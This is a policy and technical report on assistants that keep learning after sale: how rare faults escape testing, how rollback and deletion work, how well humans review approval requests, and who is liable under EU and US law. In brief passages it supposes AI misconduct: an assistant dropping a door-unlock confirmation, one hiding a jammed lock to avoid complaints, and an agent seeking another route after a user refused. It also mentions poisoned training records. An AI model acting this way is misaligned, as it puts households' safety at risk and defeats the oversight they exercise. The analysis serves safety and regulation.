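If a fault occurs at rate p, the chance that n independent trials all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, testers need this chance to be 5% or less, which takes about

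n = 3 / p

clean trials. For a rate of one in a million, that is three million trials without a single failure. Ten thousand clean trials would only rule out rates above about three in 10,000, and a fault at that rate would still cause 150,000 mistakes a day.

Software can run three million simulated requests, but something also has to judge each result correctly. A simulated home may lack whatever triggers a fault, such as a lock with a weak battery. Strictly speaking, the count of trials restarts with every update, because the earlier trials tested a different version.

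### Releasing to a few users first

In a staged release, the maker sends an update to a small part of the fleet and watches the results before sending it to everyone. If the update went to 1% of the users above, the new version would handle five million interactions and make about five serious mistakes a day. The chance of a day without any is below 1%, so the fault would almost certainly affect someone. But if only one affected user in 50 reported it, the maker would receive one report every ten days on average.

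A comparison group helps to separate new faults from everyday complaints. The maker keeps a similar million users on the old version and compares the two groups. If each group normally sends 1,000 complaints a day, chance alone would often make the daily totals differ by several dozen. Five extra complaints a day would therefore take about ten months to stand out, even if everyone affected complained. A count of doors unlocked without confirmation would reveal the same fault on the first day, since that number should be zero, but only if someone had thought to count them.

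Tests have missed much more common faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing error that began on 5 August 2025 and sent 0.8% of requests for one Claude model to the wrong type of server, which made its replies worse. That is 8,000 times the rate in the example. Anthropic tries changes on small "canary" groups first, but neither these nor its evaluations caught the error, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. On 29 August a routine change in how the company distributes traffic increased the share of misrouted requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Engineers deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the error began.

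Two other faults overlapped with this one. Users on different systems reported different symptoms, which together looked like random variation. Anthropic has since promised to run quality checks continuously on its live systems. Even so, InfoQ (2026) reports that the company's evaluations and its staff's use of the product missed three later faults in Claude Code, its coding agent.

### Version records and rollback

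When complaints about Claude rose on 29 August, Anthropic had no clear way to connect them with its recent changes. A version record makes this possible. For the unlocked door, it would list the model and skill versions in use, the notes the assistant had read, the tool call and the time. If every affected home used the same version of the door skill but different models, engineers would look at the skill first.

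The record should also include the reason for each change. One of Anthropic's faults surfaced after engineers removed an old workaround, believing they had fixed the problem it was meant to address. The workaround had also been hiding a different bug.

Rollback, which returns devices to an earlier version, is routine for ordinary software but rare in research on assistants that remember. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works and found that only 27 offered any form of rollback. None of the 27 reported how often recovery worked or what resources it used. The share of works offering rollback rose from zero before 2025 to 9.5% in 2026.

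Restoring an assistant to an earlier saved version can cause new harm. If its memory dates from before a couple separated, it may again give a former partner permission to open the door. If it restarts an interrupted task, it may pay a bill twice, as Ding and colleagues also point out. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, propose that a rollback should respect every deletion and withdrawn permission since the saved version. This would stop the former partner from regaining access, but software cannot reverse physical events, such as a burglary that happened while the door was open.

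### How fast fixes reach devices

Fixes to a cloud model take effect at once, but fixes to software on the device take longer, and some devices never get them. Jungco (2026) reported in *Google Warns Over 1 Billion Android Phones Are Now at Risk* that more than 40% of Android devices no longer received critical security updates. New Android versions also spread slowly. According to PhoneArena, only 7.5% of Android devices ran the latest version, Android 16, in December 2025, while Apple's latest system was on half of all iPhones in a count soon afterwards.

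These figures are for operating systems. An assistant that runs in the cloud or as an app can still get fixes on an old phone, but the system beneath it stays vulnerable. A fix can also be too narrow. *Unveiling the Global Landscape of Android Security Updates* (Deng, Acar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 Google finding that half of the previously unknown flaws discovered in real attacks were variations of flaws that developers had already patched.

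Car recalls show that when a fix depends on the owner, many vehicles go unrepaired. In the United States, 60% of vehicles recalled between 2014 and 2018 had been repaired by the fifth quarter of the recall, according to the road safety regulator NHTSA. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry body, puts the average completion rate at 83% for newer vehicles and 44% for those five to ten years old.

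Over-the-air updates should improve on this. AutoSoftToday's *Software Recall Statistics* (2026), an unofficial tally, counted 24 software recalls in the United States in 2026 up to 10 March. Manufacturers could fix half of them remotely, and those covered 85% of the 6.4 million vehicles affected. But a remote fix works only while the maker supports the device and the device can connect. A ten-year-old speaker that learns locally and no longer receives updates could keep a learned fault for as long as it is in use.

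### Deleting what an assistant has learned

Deleting a note may leave its content in summaries, search indexes and backups. *Always-On Agents* cites a test of whether memory systems carry a change through to everything that depends on it. The systems succeeded in 3% of one kind of task and 1% of another.

An assistant can track which notes each summary drew on and delete the summary along with them. This works, but it destroys much less when each summary covers only a small part of a conversation. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers deleted 1% of the turns in ten long conversations. When each summary covered a whole session, this erased 73.0% of the derived memories, and the assistant's score on questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When each summary covered four turns, it erased 3.8%, and the score fell from 31.8 to 30.7.

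A bad skill can also affect later ones, because the assistant learns from the records it produces while following that skill. In another study in the same survey, removing the harmful skills restored little of the lost performance. Removing everything derived from them restored more, but not all. A button to withdraw the faulty door skill would probably not be enough if the assistant had since learned a "welcome guests" routine from it.

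Removing material from a central model is harder still. Retraining without the unwanted records is certain to work but takes a lot of computation. Researchers have developed less demanding methods, known as machine unlearning, which adjust the model's weights to remove the influence of particular data. According to *Always-On Agents*, a dishonest provider could keep the data and still pass checks meant to confirm its removal.

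Deleting personal data also conflicts with tracing faults. A log that nobody can alter is excellent evidence of where a fault came from, but nobody can remove a guest's name from it.

### Privacy against inspection

Privacy International's *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?* argues for processing as much data as possible on people's own devices. Once data have left the device, the campaign group says, it is very hard to get a company to be clear about where they end up, and an update or a new policy can change how the company uses them. Local learning also has a safety advantage, because a habit that an assistant learns in one home does not spread to others.

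The argument for central checks is that some faults are too rare for a single household to notice. A household with five interactions a day would meet a one-in-a-million fault about once in 550 years. Privacy rules can hinder central checks even when the data are already in a data centre. During the 2025 faults, Anthropic's own privacy controls limited its engineers' access to conversations, especially those users had not reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

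The same conflict is sharper in federated learning. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) points out that secure aggregation protects confidentiality but can't stop anyone from sending a harmful update.

One compromise is to have each device prove that its update obeys a rule without revealing the update. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the rule is a size limit. The server drops any update whose proof fails and adds up the rest. On one core of an Apple M4 chip, the proofs took about one second for an update of 1,000 numbers and 15 seconds for 16,000. If the time kept growing in proportion, an update to a model with 10 million weights, like Google's largest Gboard model, would take about two and a half hours. The system is designed for small models, not large language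 models.

A size limit also stops only crude attacks and misses harmful updates of a plausible size. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) adds a filter that compares the direction of each update with the others and excludes those that disagree. The server publishes a proof that it applied this rule correctly, so the public can confirm that the filter ran. The proof doesn't reveal which updates were excluded, or even how many, because attackers could use that information to design updates that just pass the filter.

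Google already uses a different compromise. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which devices send encrypted records to the kind of protected hardware that Google also uses to train Gboard. There, a model with 4 billion weights sorts each record into a category, such as the topic of a voice recording. Google's analysts see only totals with random noise added. The system doesn't yet prevent leaks through side channels, such as how long a computation takes.

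This could show a maker that complaints about heating had doubled. It would be much less useful for a fault in five homes, because the noise that hides one person's record would probably hide five. Anthropic's Clio, which has a language model summarise conversations and remove private details, gives fuller descriptions. But *Urania* (2025) notes that Clio's privacy guarantee is hard to state exactly, because it depends on how well the model performs these tasks.

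For rare and serious faults, the most practical arrangement may be for devices to report only a few kinds of dangerous events, such as a door unlocked without confirmation, and to send details only if the household agrees.

### The household as overseer

Makers often ask users to confirm an assistant's actions, relying on them to catch mistakes. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this approach on 113 people with no software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Of its 18 actions, 11 were part of the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, including buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading private messages.

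One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model let through actions that looked safe and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| Who decided | Requests per person | Unassigned actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 18.0 | 59.6% |
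| A model, then the user | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user's standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Standing rules did worst, mainly because people avoided committing themselves. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved two thirds of the unassigned actions when asked. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how much a person catches.

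Some people may have been glad of the help, so not every approval was a mistake. Almost everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. The groups were also not fully random, because Yan assigned the later recruits only to the standing rules. A session of about 11 minutes can't show how months of requests affect people's attention.

Evidence from programmers suggests that people pay less attention to permission requests as they see more of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers caught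 only six that it missed.

Anthropic was promoting the automated check, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because none of their own files were at stake. But other studies of people who use AI agents also found weak review. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make the requests go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. In most of those 105, the user had switched to automatic approval.

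*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. Even someone who reads a request carefully may therefore miss the danger in it. For example, "Unlock the back door?" looks harmless to someone expecting a delivery, unless the request also shows that the idea came from a stranger's calendar invitation.

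Fewer and better approval requests would probably help. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests stronger warnings for actions that are hard to reverse. One interviewee had refused several requests, but the agent kept looking for another way. A refusal should therefore cover the goal as well as the particular step. People may also pay more attention to a plan than to single steps. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual requests. A home assistant could propose a whole new routine before starting it, and then ask only about exceptions.

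Activity logs let people check what a system did without being interrupted at the time. They help people trace a fault that someone has already noticed, but few families will read hundreds of entries to find one. People may not even know what there is to check. An audit of 2,050 real memory entries, cited in *Always-On Agents*, found that the system had created 96% of them without the user asking.

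Households are much better at noticing results, such as a cold bedroom or an open door, than at routine checking. It makes sense to give them an easy way to report what they notice and to leave most of the checking to software.

### Control of one device and knowledge of the fleet

A family that finds its back door open can read the log, delete a note from their assistant and disconnect the lock, but they can't learn from this whether the same thing happened in 500 other homes that day. If it did, the cause is probably in something the homes share, and the fault may return with the next update however carefully the family cleans up their own assistant.

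Finding that out requires public information about the fleet, such as known faults, the versions affected, the number of cases and the share of devices with the fix. US car recalls provide much of this. Makers of AI models publish it more selectively, whatever the law may require after a sale. Anthropic wrote in its account of the 2025 faults that it doesn't typically share that much technical detail.

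Public information can't replace control at home either. A tenant may read that a door skill is faulty but be unable to turn it off because the landlord holds the account.

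## Who answers for a device that changes after sale

Product law traditionally judges a product by its condition on the day of sale. This works well for a kettle. If the handle was sound when it left the factory and cracked because the owner dropped it, the maker has a good defence. An assistant that learns may behave differently a month later or in another home, so its condition at sale may do little to explain why it caused harm.

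Suppose a family in Lyon buys a smart speaker in 2027 that at first always asks for confirmation before unlocking a door. The maker collects records from many homes where confirmation proved unnecessary, and its software uses them to create a shared skill that omits this step. One evening the assistant mishears a remark at dinner and unlocks the back door. A burglar walks in that night, injures a guest, breaks the television and steals some jewellery. The speaker was fine when the family bought it, nobody in the house changed a setting, and the families whose records the maker used did nothing wrong.

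### The maker

The main EU law for this case is *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive. It makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products whether or not they were careless, and it treats software as a product even when it runs in the cloud. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public has a right to expect. When judging this, courts must consider any ability to learn after sale and the foreseeable effects of other devices in a smart home. Lawmakers explain in the preamble that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes.

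A maker can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after sale. The directive removes this defence for software, updates and connected services within the maker's control, and a maker keeps control as long as it can send updates. The speaker's maker could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That argument looks weak here because the test is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the company knew, and in 2026 researchers published experiments on how shared skills become unsafe.

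The maker's best argument may be that skipping the question didn't make the speaker defective, because most families found the question tiresome and nothing went wrong. A warning in the manual wouldn't be enough to make a defective speaker safe. But if the maker restored the question after the burglary, that wouldn't by itself prove the earlier version was defective.

The burglar's part in the harm doesn't reduce what the maker owes. The directive covers the guest's injuries and the broken television. It may not cover the stolen jewellery, because it applies to "damage to, or destruction of" property and excludes pure economic loss, and the jewellery may be undamaged. For that loss, the family might have to rely on other national law or on its insurer.

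In the United States, product liability is mostly a matter of state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product at all, so a family might have to show that the maker was careless.

### The model supplier, the owner and the other families

Several other parties contributed to the open door. The table shows where each would probably stand under the directive.

| Party | Liability under the directive | What could change the answer |
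|---|---|---|
| Maker of the lock | Liable if it built in the assistant or agreed to the connection, and this made the lock defective | Having merely made the connection technically possible |
| Supplier of the model | Liable if a defect in the model made the speaker defective | Proof that the fault lay in the speaker's design or the speaker maker's instructions |
| Owner of the speaker | Not liable as a manufacturer | Substantially modifying the speaker and then selling it commercially |
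| Families whose records taught it | Not liable as manufacturers | Other national law, if somebody poisoned the records on purpose |

The lock maker's liability depends on how closely it worked with the speaker's maker. Presenting voice control as part of the lock counts as agreeing to the connection, but recommending a brand of assistant doesn't. A badge that advertises compatibility may or may not count as agreement.

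The model supplier would probably reply that its model worked properly and the speaker maker's skill was at fault. The guest wouldn't have to settle that argument. If both companies are liable for the same damage, the guest can claim the full amount from either, and the companies can then divide the cost. A small software company can agree in advance with the speaker maker that the maker won't recover the software company's share from it, but no contract can limit what the guest receives. If the model is free, open-source software developed outside any business, its developer is exempt, and a maker that builds it into a speaker is liable for its defects.

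An owner who carelessly failed to install an available fix might receive less compensation. The owner's carelessness shouldn't reduce the guest's claim, because the guest isn't responsible for it. The guest could also sue the owner, but would need another legal basis, such as negligence. The same applies to a claim against a landlord who controls the account but neither made nor modified the device.

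The directive has no category for people whose behaviour a product has learned from. That seems fair, since each family skipped the question when it was safe to do so, and only the maker could see that the general rule left out those circumstances. If someone had planted false records, the guest could still claim the full amount from the maker, who would have a better chance of tracing the attacker.

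### Proving what the assistant had learned

The guest has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the maker holds most of the evidence. Under the European Union's liability directive, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant records once the guest shows that the claim is plausible. If the maker doesn't disclose them, the court presumes that the speaker was defective. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect, or its link to the damage, if the guest shows that it is likely. The maker can try to rebut either presumption.

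A record of which version of the skill was running would settle much of the dispute. A maker who leaves out legally required logging faces a presumption that the product is defective.

A court can find a product defective simply because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This helps with a batch of faulty kettles, but it is unclear what counts as a series when networked devices keep learning after sale. Two speakers from the same factory may run different skills, and the same faulty skill may run on both a speaker and a television.

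### Old devices and new behaviour

According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states had until that date to write it into national law. The 1985 directive still governs older products, so neighbours with the same assistant could have different rights if one bought the speaker a year earlier.

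The European Union's directive treats a product as newly supplied at the moment an update or continuous learning substantially modifies it, so an update could bring an old speaker under the new rules. Where no product safety rule defines a substantial modification, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment didn't foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change an existing one or increase the risk.

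This also affects how long people can claim. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to emerge, unless the person has already started proceedings. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period. These devices can still change after ten years. In 2026, Google began bringing a new assistant mode to a line of speakers that dates from 2016. If the Lyon family's speaker learned to skip the question in 2038, the family would probably have a claim only if the change counted as a substantial modification.

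The definition gives makers a reason to predict many changes in their first risk assessment. A maker that wrote in 2027 that the assistant might learn when to ask for confirmation could later argue that this change was foreseen and so didn't start a new ten-year period. The argument wouldn't help within the first ten years, because the maker remains liable for software under its control.

### Which AI Act rules apply

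The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, and two of those duties suit the door skill well. If a high-risk system keeps learning, Article 15 requires its provider to address feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A similar loop would arise if sessions that used the door skill became evidence for keeping it. The provider must also repeat the conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the rules, after any substantial modification. Changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

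Most home assistants are probably not subject to either duty. An AI system can qualify as high-risk by being a safety component of a product that requires an outside conformity assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, narrowed what counts as a safety function. Lawmakers explain that the term excludes AI meant solely for user assistance, automation or convenience, which describes most of what a smart speaker does.

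The new definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, so an assistant that controls a front door might qualify. But it would be high-risk only if the product also required an outside assessment, and makers of radio equipment, which includes smart speakers, can often assess their own products. An assistant that infers emotions from a voice could be high-risk anyway, because the Act lists emotion recognition separately.

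The July amendment also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list, such as emotion recognition, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A type of device already on the market by the relevant date can stay on sale without meeting those duties until its design changes significantly. It is unclear whether behaviour the device has learned would count as a change in its design.

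The Act's ban on manipulation covers home assistants and has applied since February 2025. It forbids deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An assistant that learned to hide a jammed lock to avoid complaints might come close to breaking the ban. Ordinary flattery would usually fall well short of significant harm, even when it makes someone's judgement worse.

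General product safety law fills part of the gap. *The general safety requirement and its assessment* reproduces the EU rule that authorities must, where relevant, consider a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" when they judge whether it is safe. The rule covers the door skill in principle, but it sets no limit on mistaken unlockings.

### Reporting and update duties

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of connected products. Makers have had to report certain security problems since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026), and most of the Act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027. cyberresilienceact.eu's *The CRA; Annexes I–VIII* lists home virtual assistants and smart door locks as "important" products, which face a stricter conformity procedure than ordinary ones.

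If the speaker's maker learns at nine on Monday morning that attackers planted the records behind the door skill and are using it to enter homes, it must send an early warning by nine on Tuesday and a fuller notification by nine on Thursday. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. The reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. The maker must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves.

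The maker's duty to report is much less certain if the assistant learned the same skill from ordinary families' records. Nobody has exploited a vulnerability in that case, so the maker would have to report it only if it counts as a severe security incident. Under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, that includes anything capable of harming a product's ability to protect important functions. A lock that opens without confirmation might qualify, but the maker could argue that its assistant made an ordinary mistake. The Act leaves other safety risks to other product laws, so whether the maker owes an early warning could depend on who taught the assistant, even though the lock opens without confirmation in both cases.

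From December 2027, makers must also provide security updates for at least five years, or for a product's expected life if that is shorter. Consumer products should normally install these updates automatically, but users must be able to postpone them or turn automatic updates off. Where technically feasible, makers should supply security updates separately from new features. Separating them is easy enough for a lock's software, but may not be possible when a company replaces a whole language model.

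Users must also be able to reset a product to its original state. For a speaker, a reset could clear the notes and settings stored at home, but it wouldn't bring back the cloud model the company used at the time of sale. The product must record relevant security activity unless the user opts out. A family that opts out gains some privacy but may later lack the best evidence of why, for example, its door opened.

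### How cars differ

Regulators have more experience with cars that change after sale. UN Regulations 155 and 156 have applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to manage the risk of cyberattacks throughout a vehicle's life and to report their monitoring results to the approval authority at least once a year.

Under Regulation 156, which covers software updates, a manufacturer must be able to identify the approved software in each car and must check before every update whether the change affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer may need an extended approval before releasing the update. The manufacturer must also inform owners about updates, and if an over-the-air update fails, the car must return to its earlier software or enter a safe state. If a voice assistant learned to open a garage without asking, the change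 would probably not affect anything the authority approved, so the manufacturer could document the change and release it.

The AI Act affects cars mostly through these separate vehicle rules. Only a few of its articles apply directly to high-risk AI in vehicles. Article 109 of the European Union's *EU AI Act* requires future vehicle rules on AI safety components to take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account. The July amendment moved machinery to the same arrangement.

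In the United States, car manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the government doesn't approve models in advance. Manufacturers must recall vehicles if a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety. The repair can be a software update, so the car may be fixed at the owner's home.

In early 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars whose experimental driving software could let them roll through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour. The software did this only under certain conditions, including when it detected no relevant traffic or pedestrians nearby. Tesla had introduced the feature in October 2020 and knew of no crashes or injuries from it. The company disabled the feature with an over-the-air update after meeting the road safety regulator NHTSA.

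Both systems left out a safety step in situations where it usually made no difference, but Tesla had chosen this behaviour, whereas the speaker learned to skip its question. The recall required Tesla to publish the number of cars, the defect and the remedy, although nobody had been hurt. A speaker maker that treated the door skill as an ordinary mistake could restore the question overnight and might never have to publish how many homes had used the skill.

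### Children's recordings

Whether a maker had a right to use people's records is a separate question from whether it is liable for a burglary. In the best-known case, the US government, acting for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), accused Amazon in May 2023 of keeping children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely by default and failing to delete all the transcripts when parents asked. The FTC also objected that Amazon had kept data it could use to improve Alexa's understanding of children. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to settle.

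The July 2023 court order included the $25 million penalty and required Amazon to delete inactive child accounts, along with certain recordings and location data. It also barred Amazon from using voice and location data to create or improve products after someone had asked for that data to be deleted. But it did not require Amazon to delete models it had already trained. An FTC settlement that year with Ring, Amazon's doorbell and camera company, did require Ring to delete models and algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully. If the Lyon speaker's skill came partly from children's recordings, an order like the Alexa one could remove the recordings and leave the skill in use.

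The FTC revised its children's privacy rule in 2025, and companies had to comply with most of the changes by 22 April 2026. Companies covered by the rule generally need a parent's consent to collect personal information, which now includes voiceprints, from children under 13, and they can't keep it indefinitely. They need separate consent to disclose it to other companies for purposes that aren't integral to the service, which the FTC says include AI training. A company may process a child's spoken request without consent if it uses the recording only to respond and then deletes it immediately.

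The rule applies to services aimed at children and to companies that know they are collecting a child's data. It may therefore not cover a general-purpose speaker that picks up a visiting six-year-old's voice, which leaves the child in much the same position as any other bystander.

### Approving changes before they happen

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced a similar problem with medical devices. If every improvement to an AI program needed a new application, patients might wait months for a better version. In December 2022, Congress therefore gave the FDA explicit power to approve planned changes in advance, and the agency published final guidance for AI devices two years later.

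A manufacturer submits a three-part plan with its device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, sets out how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application, provided it follows the agreed methods. A change outside the plan may need a new application. For example, a plan might let a company retrain its scan-reading software on images from new scanners, as long as the new version misses no more tumours than the old one. The guidance allows for changes that differ between hospitals, which makes it relevant to assistants that adapt to each home.

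A plan for the Lyon speaker might allow new accents, faster replies and fewer confirmation questions about lights, but forbid any change that removes the confirmation for a lock. When the shared skill stopped asking for that confirmation, the maker would have to block the change or apply for permission. The plan could also set a limit, such as one mistaken unlocking per million commands. The maker could test against that limit in simulation, but the tests would have to include the kind of dinner conversation that the assistant misinterpreted.

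The approach works less well for the rest of what an assistant does. A scan reader has one task and its errors are fairly clear, but a home assistant gives recipes, settles arguments and books restaurants, so nobody could list every useful change in advance. Household assistants also have no equivalent of the FDA, so a new or existing authority would have to approve the plans.

Advance approval therefore seems worth trying for changes to a short list of dangerous actions, such as unlocking doors, opening garages, operating cookers and calling for help after a fall. Other changes could go ahead without it. The list would have to cover indirect routes, because an assistant might open a door through a routine labelled only "welcome guests".

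### Approval, reporting, liability or lighter rules

Supporters of approval for every major change can argue that compensation doesn't undo an injury, and that one release can reach millions of homes before anyone complains. Critics answer that approval delays repairs as well as faults. Suppose each update contains a fix that would prevent 500 serious mistakes a day, and approval takes 30 days. The delay then allows 15,000 mistakes per update. Suppose also that a faulty door skill would cause 5,000 mistaken unlockings a day and go unnoticed for 30 days, for a total of 150,000. If the mistakes are equally serious, approval prevents more of them than it allows only if it stops such a fault in more than one update in ten. Such faults are surely rarer than that in routine updates, but they might not be in updates that remove a safeguard.

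A maker with duties to monitor and report can release a change immediately, provided it watches for harm and tells the authorities. This keeps fixes fast and produces information that other companies can use. But somebody has to recognise the problem first, and a maker that records only whether the door opened would count the Lyon family's evening as a success.

Liability after harm leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which usually knows most about its own product. It also provides compensation for the injured person, which neither approval nor a report does. Europeans are now debating whether the Product Liability Directive is enough. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European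 Parliament, about the resulting gaps, including how hard it is to assign responsibility among the companies that contribute to an AI system.

The Product Liability Directive leaves a gap for harm during testing. A maker has a defence if it never placed the product on the market, so liability for an accident with a prototype in a volunteer's home would probably depend on national law.

*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers from the parties that support the Commission's president disagree about reviving the idea. A Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The comparison works well for a speaker that unlocks a door, but less well for bad advice, because people may reasonably disagree about whether the product failed.

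Lighter rules would cut companies' costs and could also get fixes to users sooner. If each change brings paperwork and legal risk, a maker may bundle fixes into rare, large releases, which arrive later and make faults harder to trace. The European Union's July amendment cites more practical reasons for delay. Technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, and companies faced a heavier burden than lawmakers had expected. The delay gives everyone time to prepare, but companies will sell many more learning devices before the duties begin.

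These positions conflict less if the rules depend on what a change can do. A new joke or a better recipe hardly needs regulatory review. Prior approval looks reasonable for a change that lets an assistant unlock doors with fewer checks, but the maker should be able to restore the old safeguard without waiting for approval. Reporting and liability would still matter for the faults that approval misses.

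### Faults that no single device shows

Some faults are visible only in the figures for a whole fleet. Suppose an assistant used by a million elderly people learns to keep bedrooms slightly too cold, because users thank it for lower bills. In a typical winter, 1,000 of them go to hospital with breathing problems. This winter 1,200 do, and the company's data leave little doubt that the assistant caused the increase. The chance that it caused any particular patient's illness is still only

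(1,200 − 1,000) / 1,200 = 17%

unless something else distinguishes that patient from the others. Even the relaxed rule in the Product Liability Directive requires a likely link, so all 1,200 claims could fail although the assistant had put 200 people in hospital. Courts could instead award each patient a sixth of the damages, but the directive doesn't provide for this.

If the assistant wasted €10 of heating in each of a million homes, the total loss would be €10 million, but few families would go to court over €10. They also couldn't claim under the directive, which excludes purely financial losses. They might be able to bring a collective claim under consumer law, but only if they found out about the waste.

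Devices can cause a fault together even when none is defective on its own. If 100 cars on one estate all start charging at midnight to get cheap electricity, as their owners wanted, they can overload the local supply. Courts can consider how a product affects other products used with it, but applying that idea to a stranger's car down the road would stretch it. If the cars come from six manufacturers, each can say that its cars alone would not have caused the overload.

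Supervision of a shared fault can also be divided between regulators. Under the July amendment, the EU's AI Office generally supervises an assistant when the same corporate group develops both the assistant and its general-purpose model, as Google does with Gemini on its speakers. Vehicle authorities deal with the safety of a Volvo that uses Gemini. If a flaw in the model affected both products, evidence from the speaker and the car could go to different offices, and neither might know about the other's evidence.
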